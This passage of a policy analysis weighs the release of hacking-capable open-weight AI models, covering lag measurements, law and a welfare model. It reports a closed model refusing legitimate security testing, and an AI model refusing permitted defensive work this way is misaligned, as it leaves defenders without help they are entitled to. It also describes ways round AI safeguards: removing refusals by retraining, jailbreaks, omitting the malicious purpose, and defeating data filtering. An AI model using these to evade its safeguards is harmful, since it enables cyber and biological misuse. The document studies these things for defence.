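The developer has a good case for publishing A, which eventually helps defenders slightly more than attackers. Publishing B immediately would raise the number of attacks in the first year from 200 to 480. If the developer instead gave B only to trusted defenders for six months before publishing it, and they finished their repairs in that time, there would be 280 attacks that year, 100 in the first half and 180 in the second. The country would still face 160 extra attacks in every later year, unless the developer withheld the weights permanently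 and nobody else published an equal model.

If a foreign company publishes an equal model on the same day, attackers will have the capability whatever the developer decides. The marginal risk of publishing B then falls to nearly zero, so the marginal-risk view favours publishing it. The threshold view still favours withholding B, because B is as capable as before and remains above any fixed threshold.

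The marginal-risk view has a weakness here. If each company expects the other to publish, each can justify its own release by correctly saying that it adds almost no risk, and the country still gets 280 more attacks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that developers may need to coordinate and that their method does not make developers do so.

The choice of comparison matters just as much, and Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on what would have happened without a release. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) points out that official US tests compared GLM-5.3 with American models, including some that only vetted users could get. GLM-5.3 looks more like Model A when measured against those models, but more like Model B when measured against what an ordinary criminal could obtain in early August. The second comparison is the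 right one for marginal risk, since a model that attackers cannot use does not add to the risk they already pose. Scaling the tests to the best closed models, as Tse and colleagues do, could therefore understate how much risk a release adds.

### Commercial interests, access lists and foreign releases

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would profit if governments restricted cheaper open ones. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports the suspicion that this explains its position. Amodei answers that protection from competition "has never been my goal". But he also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), and both would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The safety argument may still be right, but Anthropic's interest is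 a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake. Some exists for GLM-5.3, where Anthropic's findings on the model's abilities broadly matched those of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, according to Kumari. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3, has an interest too, and the framework it helped write presents that release as an example of staged access.

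Providers currently decide who qualifies for trusted access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and government might eventually be better suited to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body would partly address the worry about concentrated power, but the developer would still own the model and could decline to offer it.

The lists are also far too short. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Governments can shorten the lists further. The US order of 12 June cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s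 Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the restrictions as an opening for Chinese companies. People whom American companies or the US government shut out have a good reason to download a Chinese model, and American companies cannot monitor what they do with it.

Foreign releases are the most serious problem for the threshold view. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on stronger defences. Events have partly supported his view. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later, and less than five months after Glasswing began. But stronger defences take time to build, and those months gave trusted defenders a chance to find flaws and start repairing them. Withholding by one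 company is therefore best seen as a delay. It helps most when that company is well ahead and defenders are repairing flaws, and much less once someone else has published an equal model.

Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible, because China would also be at risk from them.

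### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act does not prohibit publishing weights. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the Act classes their model as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Because developers cannot easily monitor a published model, the code encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to users, according to Özcan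 and colleagues.

The US Congress had not passed a general law on releasing advanced models by early December. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks, but it does not require them to keep weights closed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

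Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which they say would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None of the three would override stricter state laws, unlike the Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

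A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, as Benedetto and Lewis (2026) explain in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. Developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded, so the bill could amount to a ban on publishing open-weight models if its final text covered them. Other legislators want more open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what Congress will now do about AI and that states may act sooner.

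China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities. The national standards body TC260 has recommended that developers of open models work with open-source communities to disclose risks and define prohibited uses. Z.ai's two-week delay was the company's own decision.

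## How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

The time gained by withholding model weights depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. To measure this lag, testers give open and closed models the same hacking tasks, find the closed model whose results the open one matches, and count the months between the two releases. Most estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months. The lag varies considerably with the kind of task, and closed models have improved sharply since the summer.

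### Short tasks and whole attacks

AISI published its first comparison in July 2026. One part had 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws, reverse engineering or cryptography. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would normally need. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten years, and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

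GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four difficulty levels, though the evidence is weak at the top level, which had only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other part used cyber ranges, mainly one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The models started with access to the network, and each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro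 was therefore more than seven months behind on whole attacks, outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. If the problem is sustaining long plans, the lag could shrink without anyone training an open model to hack, since developers want their models to handle long tasks of every kind.

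In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the old and new ranges overlap, so it is hard to say by how much.

Open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could pay for about 70 full runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but they help much less with an attack in which it gets stuck at the same step every time.

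### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Testers award marks for 16 signs of progress, the most serious of which is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% of the available marks and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an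 average of 20. All of Kimi K3's marks were for partial progress, which would rarely be enough for a real attacker.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven.

The size of the lag depends on whether it is measured by first success or by reliability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3, an open model, did so in July. Measured by first success, open models were between three and four months behind, but in July they were still far less reliable than the leading closed models.

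An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. At a true success rate of one in ten, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten runs are a small sample, though, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The Last Ones also has no defenders, while a real network may have staff who notice the failed attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access.

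### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 closed part of this gap within weeks. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, but about four months behind the leading US systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with a direct comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, Kumari reports. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a second benchmark, which Anthropic keeps private, models have to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 did this in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. Kimi K3 and another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular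 Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also completed none, so the ability is new within the year to both open models and Anthropic's own.

These results put GLM-5.3 level with a closed model nearly five months older. They fit CAISI's estimate reasonably well but don't mean that open models had caught up with September's closed models.

Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. The second test is directly relevant to the patch gap because both flaws were already public.

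GLM-5.3 did less well on long attacks. Irregular, an AI security company, gave it 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Counting every attack completed at least once makes a model that succeeds only occasionally look more reliable than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's average success rate as 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

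Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking tests into an index. In October, the index placed the open model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. The gap was smaller on Epoch's index of general ability, where open models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

| Tester | Open model | Test | Lag |
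|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | About 4 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | September assessment | About 4 months |
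| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

### Closed models in December: the Zero Energy range

By the autumn, the best closed models were finishing The Last Ones too often for the results to show which was best. AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that watches for attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route deliberately built in for the attacker.

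The models had to gain administrative control of the research network. They started with a connection to the range but no login details, and had no internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

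The typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several features of the test that made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the alerts or responding to them, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked fixes issued from September onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so the result is weak evidence of how well they break in from outside. In other respects the range may have been harder to attack than a real network, because it had no old equipment, careless users or forgotten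 accounts, all of which a typical hospital has.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise the networks of some British organisations on their own. He estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to six months and expected them to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. A lag of that length, counted from AISI's announcement on 1 December, would end roughly between April and June.

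This forecast assumes the lag stays the same. In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 then reproduced one of these jumps, in exploit-writing, in under five months. The Irregular results suggest that open models had not reproduced the jump in whole attacks, and Zero Energy is a whole attack. Haigh's date seems reasonable for planning, though open models could take longer on networks like this one.

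### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in the gap comes from the kind of task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios. The gap is wider when a model has to build a complete exploit and widest when it has to carry out a long attack. The ranking of closed models also changes from test to test. CAISI found that Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, by 57% to 41%, but that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on a set of 285 security puzzles.

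CAISI combines results from many tests into a single measure of the lag, using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. The combined score is less sensitive to one lucky result, but it depends on which tests are included. Kimi K3's score was much less certain than other models' scores because ExploitBench was the only test included for it.

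A model may also have seen the test material before. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code, the model had recalled code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Such a score may overstate how well the model would do on a hospital supplier's private software, which it is unlikely to have memorised.

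Token limits set how long a model can keep trying, so a low limit may stop a model that would have succeeded with more time. A determined attacker can pay for more tokens than the testers did. In AISI's short tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of 96 tasks, but nobody has shown the same for whole attacks.

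Scores also depend on the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. AISI did not tune this software for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Small differences in set-up can shift a score even for the same model on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation in early July and 24% in the joint assessment later that month. A lead of two or three points between different models therefore means very little.

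The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards before testing them, because a blocked request doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. This is the right way to measure how far open developers have to go to catch up, but it overstates the gap between open models and what a criminal can use, because the public versions of the closed models block some requests.

These tests had no active defenders, which mostly makes every model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. This could also distort the measured lag between open and closed models if one kind is better at avoiding detection, which none of the tests measured.

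### Who has to wait

When a developer withholds a model, attackers may have to wait for it, but so may a hospital's security staff and the volunteers who maintain a small open-source library. Commey uses the model of substitutes introduced earlier to compare these waits and assess which release policy leaves society best off.

The model covers sophisticated adversaries, opportunists and defenders. The developer chooses between controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The welfare from each policy is

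W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here *b(t)* is the benefit people get from the model at time *t*, including privacy and competition, and *H(t)* is the expected harm. Harm grows with adversaries' lead in capability over defenders, and can grow faster than the lead itself. Misuse by opportunists adds to the harm. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight, and *I* is a one-off loss for irreversible actions, chiefly the release of the weights.

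Under controlled access, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ, so at Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, adversaries wait about 12.6 months and defenders about 17. Commey proves that withholding gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D.

That alone does not justify publishing. On the one-year figures given earlier, publishing a model that is equally useful to everyone adds 0.50 units of capability to defenders and 0.39 to sophisticated adversaries. If a unit prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in adversaries' hands, the net benefit is 0.11. But opportunists had no other way to get the capability, so they gain a full unit. If their unit does 5% as much harm as a sophisticated adversary's, the net benefit falls to 0.06. If it does 20%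 as much, publication causes a net harm of 0.09. So even if withholding mainly delays defenders, a fairly small amount of opportunistic crime can make publication do more harm than good, before counting the irreversible loss.

Early access for selected defenders has a stricter test to pass. It gives them an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

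μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The table applies the formula to two invented organisations, keeping λ_S at 0.95. One is a software supplier that takes two months on average to repair its product (μ = 6). The other is a hospital that takes a year on average, because it must wait for its equipment manufacturers (μ = 1).

| Organisation | Two weeks' early access | Six months' early access |
|---|---|---|
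| Supplier, two months on average | 20% | 84% |
| Hospital, one year on average | 4% | 32% |

Six months of early access would usually be enough for the supplier, but the hospital would still be unprotected about two times in three. Two weeks, the time Z.ai took over GLM-5.3, would help neither much. If adversaries found substitutes in five months on average, which is closer to the measured lag, the chance that six months is enough would fall to 70% for the supplier and 24% for the hospital. These figures assume that the developer selected both organisations for early access. A hospital that was not selected would benefit only from other people's repairs, and would have to wait if it wanted the model for its own systems.

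Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But only finished repairs count as protection in this calculation.

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model on three sets of 2,048 combinations of its thirteen inputs. Each of the four policies was best for some combinations, and how often each was best depended strongly on the limits Commey set for the inputs. The model therefore cannot be used to choose a policy until somebody measures the inputs, above all how quickly each group finds substitutes and how quickly defenders deploy repairs.

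The measured lags help with the first of these and show two weaknesses in the model. It assumes that a substitute is equally likely to arrive at any time, so with an average wait of five and a half months, adversaries would have a 42% chance of finding one within three months. Open models have usually taken at least four months to catch up, so the first three months of withholding are probably safer than the model implies, unless the withheld AI model leaks or is stolen.

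The model's other weakness is that it assumes adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. When a company publishes weights, both can download them on the same day, so neither gets access first. The advantage then goes to whoever already has the hardware and staff to use them.

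## Whether safeguards survive publication

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the safeguards around the model, so the model's safety is limited by how hard its trained-in safeguards are to remove. Closed models keep both kinds of safeguards, but this helps only to the extent that the provider's safeguards work.

### Which safeguards remain after download

Developers build safeguards into a model in three main ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Data filtering removes dangerous material from its training text so that it never learns it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the finished model hard to retrain for harm.

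Besides the monitoring, identity checks and bans described earlier, a provider can add filters, usually smaller models that check requests and answers. It can also correct or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

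| Safeguard | After download |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains, but users can remove it |
| Data filtering | Remains, but users can supply the missing knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | Remains until someone retrains the model enough |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can switch them off |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | Lost, unless a hosting company runs its own |
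| Correction or withdrawal | Lost for every existing copy |

Developers can publish safety filters. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. A hospital could use it to check its patient chatbot's replies, but an attacker running their own copy of a model would leave it out.

Safeguards that protect the user are more likely to last, because the user has no reason to remove them. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort its email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward patient records. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the most effective of 31 public attacks of this kind, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that an automated system kept improving for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as US closed models.

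### How often open models refuse

Tests of GLM-5.2's refusals seem to contradict each other. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a public jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals), and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

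The wording of the tasks probably explains this. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose, and it worked on all of them without refusing. An attacker may therefore only need to leave out the reason for the request. AISI describes its own tests of open models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards", though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering.

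Training a model to refuse such tasks also hinders security staff, who make the same requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. Such refusals protect well against criminals, but similar caution in closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators in July.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it answered more than the US models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

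CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for copies altered in this way. Many are probably versions of the same few models, so the number is a poor measure of the danger, but with altered copies already available, most users would not have to alter a model themselves.

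Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 give the clearest measure of what an attacker loses by removing refusals. Fasano and colleagues report that the model went along with harmful work 64% to 100% of the time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains that this range comes from three tests. The rate was 64% under one prompting technique, 92% under another, and 100% for a copy whose refusals Anthropic had weakened. The last figure therefore does not describe the model as Z.ai published it. Customers cannot alter Claude's weights, so only the first two figures can be compared directly with Claude, which did none of the harmful work.

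On three standard sets of harmful requests, the altered copy refused only about 2%, 3% and 12%. It did as well as the original on science tests and scored only a few per cent lower on some hacking tests. The computing cost about $4,400, which an organised gang could easily afford.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so removing the refusals reduces its ability only slightly. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary text, and the others from text without material related to biological threats.

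The researchers avoided handling dangerous information by working with knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and treated any training document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. The stricter filter removed every suspect document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. In the looser version, a small model reviewed the suspect documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless, which cut removals there to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

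The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but a test-taker can sometimes guess the answers to these without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original four-option version of the test. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. But their check on harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the removed material, so the study cannot show how well a filtered model would work in an infectious-disease ward.

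O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this attack for all 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Retraining the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A hospital that trained a model further on its own discharge letters could therefore disable a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

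Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of them withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the dangerous subjects, which worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores on those subjects.

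How serious this weakness is depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could read easily found information without a model. But a model that can explain a difficult paper may still help someone who can find the paper but not understand it. Filtering protects most when the knowledge is scattered or hard to obtain.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The harmless test questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. A state weapons programme could probably assemble one, but most individuals could not.

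Their models were small and much less capable than the leading ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, and a model that size might infer some of the missing facts from the harmless text that remained. Casper and colleagues report mixed results from other models. Filtering removed much of the biorisk knowledge in some studies but was ineffective in one attempt on gpt-oss. They also report that it seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to know why some attempts worked and others did not.

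Filtering suits biology better than hacking because dangerous biological knowledge is largely specific facts found in a small share of documents, and a model can write letters or software without them. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, such as how programs use memory and how computers identify one another on a network. Removing all of this would leave a model that programs poorly and that defenders could not use to find and repair flaws. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

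Filtering has two further problems when applied to hacking. A model attacking a program can usually see the program's code or responses, and filtering does not stop models from using information supplied to them. Models can also learn to hack by practice. According to Axios, Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Leaving out this practice would probably limit a model's hacking more than removing books about hacking from its training data, but it would also make the model less useful to defenders.

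### Testing the worst version before release

Since users can retrain a published model, its developer can try to find out before release how dangerous they could make it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in which it could write and run code.

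OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry, a danger threshold under the company's Preparedness Framework. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High, and the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the level. OpenAI also tested for marginal risk, meaning whether the release would add much to the biological abilities of existing open models. The model passed this test too, since another open model already scored about as well or better on most of the biology tests.

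The design is strong because the testers had OpenAI's training methods and computing power, which few attackers could match. Testing with web access also covered cases where the user supplies information the model lacks. But the result reflects the methods available in the summer of 2025, and someone with better training methods or better software for running agents could get more out of the same weights today.

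In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise the test because OpenAI judged itself by its own framework, without outside oversight, and because the existing models used for comparison keep changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The next developer can use those models as its baseline, so small additions to the risk accumulate.

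Safety practice for open models has been uneven in 2026. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' hacking risks reportedly covered only closed models at the time. Z.ai had partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, but Anthropic tested its altered copy about a month after the release, too late to affect the decision. Tests of altered copies would be more useful if an independent body ran them before release.

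### How well closed models' safeguards work

Closed models' safeguards fail too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to studies cited by Casper and colleagues, customers of some closed models can also weaken refusals by paying the provider to train the model further. The provider can inspect the training material, however. Once a provider learns of a jailbreak, it can block it for every user, while a developer of open weights can only fix the next version. This advantage is small if the provider is slow to learn of the jailbreak.

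In early June 2026 Anthropic wrote that releasing models of Mythos's ability to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. About a week later it released Fable 5 to the public, and *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners* (2026) quoted the earlier statement. Fable 5's filters send suspicious requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that the filters diverted fewer than 5% of requests and that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of trying. These results are encouraging, but attackers have far longer than 1,000 hours, and within days the US government cited a narrow way around the safeguards as its reason for restricting the model.

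Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on monitoring. It describes notable cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the hacking cases had already caused serious damage. In one, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities does not prevent this, because the key belongs to a genuine customer. In another, attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Banning the attacker afterwards would do little to help a hospital whose supplier had been attacked in this way, though it might protect the next target.

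Anthropic found no malicious hacking done with Fable or Mythos models. This may mean that their safeguards work better, but a company can report only the misuse it notices, and Fable had been on general sale for less than three months.

In the same investigations, Anthropic found five cases in which scientists used or tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts, used the findings to improve its safeguards and shared some of the findings with governments and other AI companies. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic could not say that the scientists meant harm. Work of this kind can also lead to vaccines and treatments, so some of the bans may have stopped useful research. The five cases were only a selection. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to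 develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research projects in 30 days of activity.

*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Filters blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, but weaker models helped with planning and data analysis. Anthropic could piece together the purpose of the work because it had the messages. If the researcher had used a downloaded model, its developer would not have seen them.

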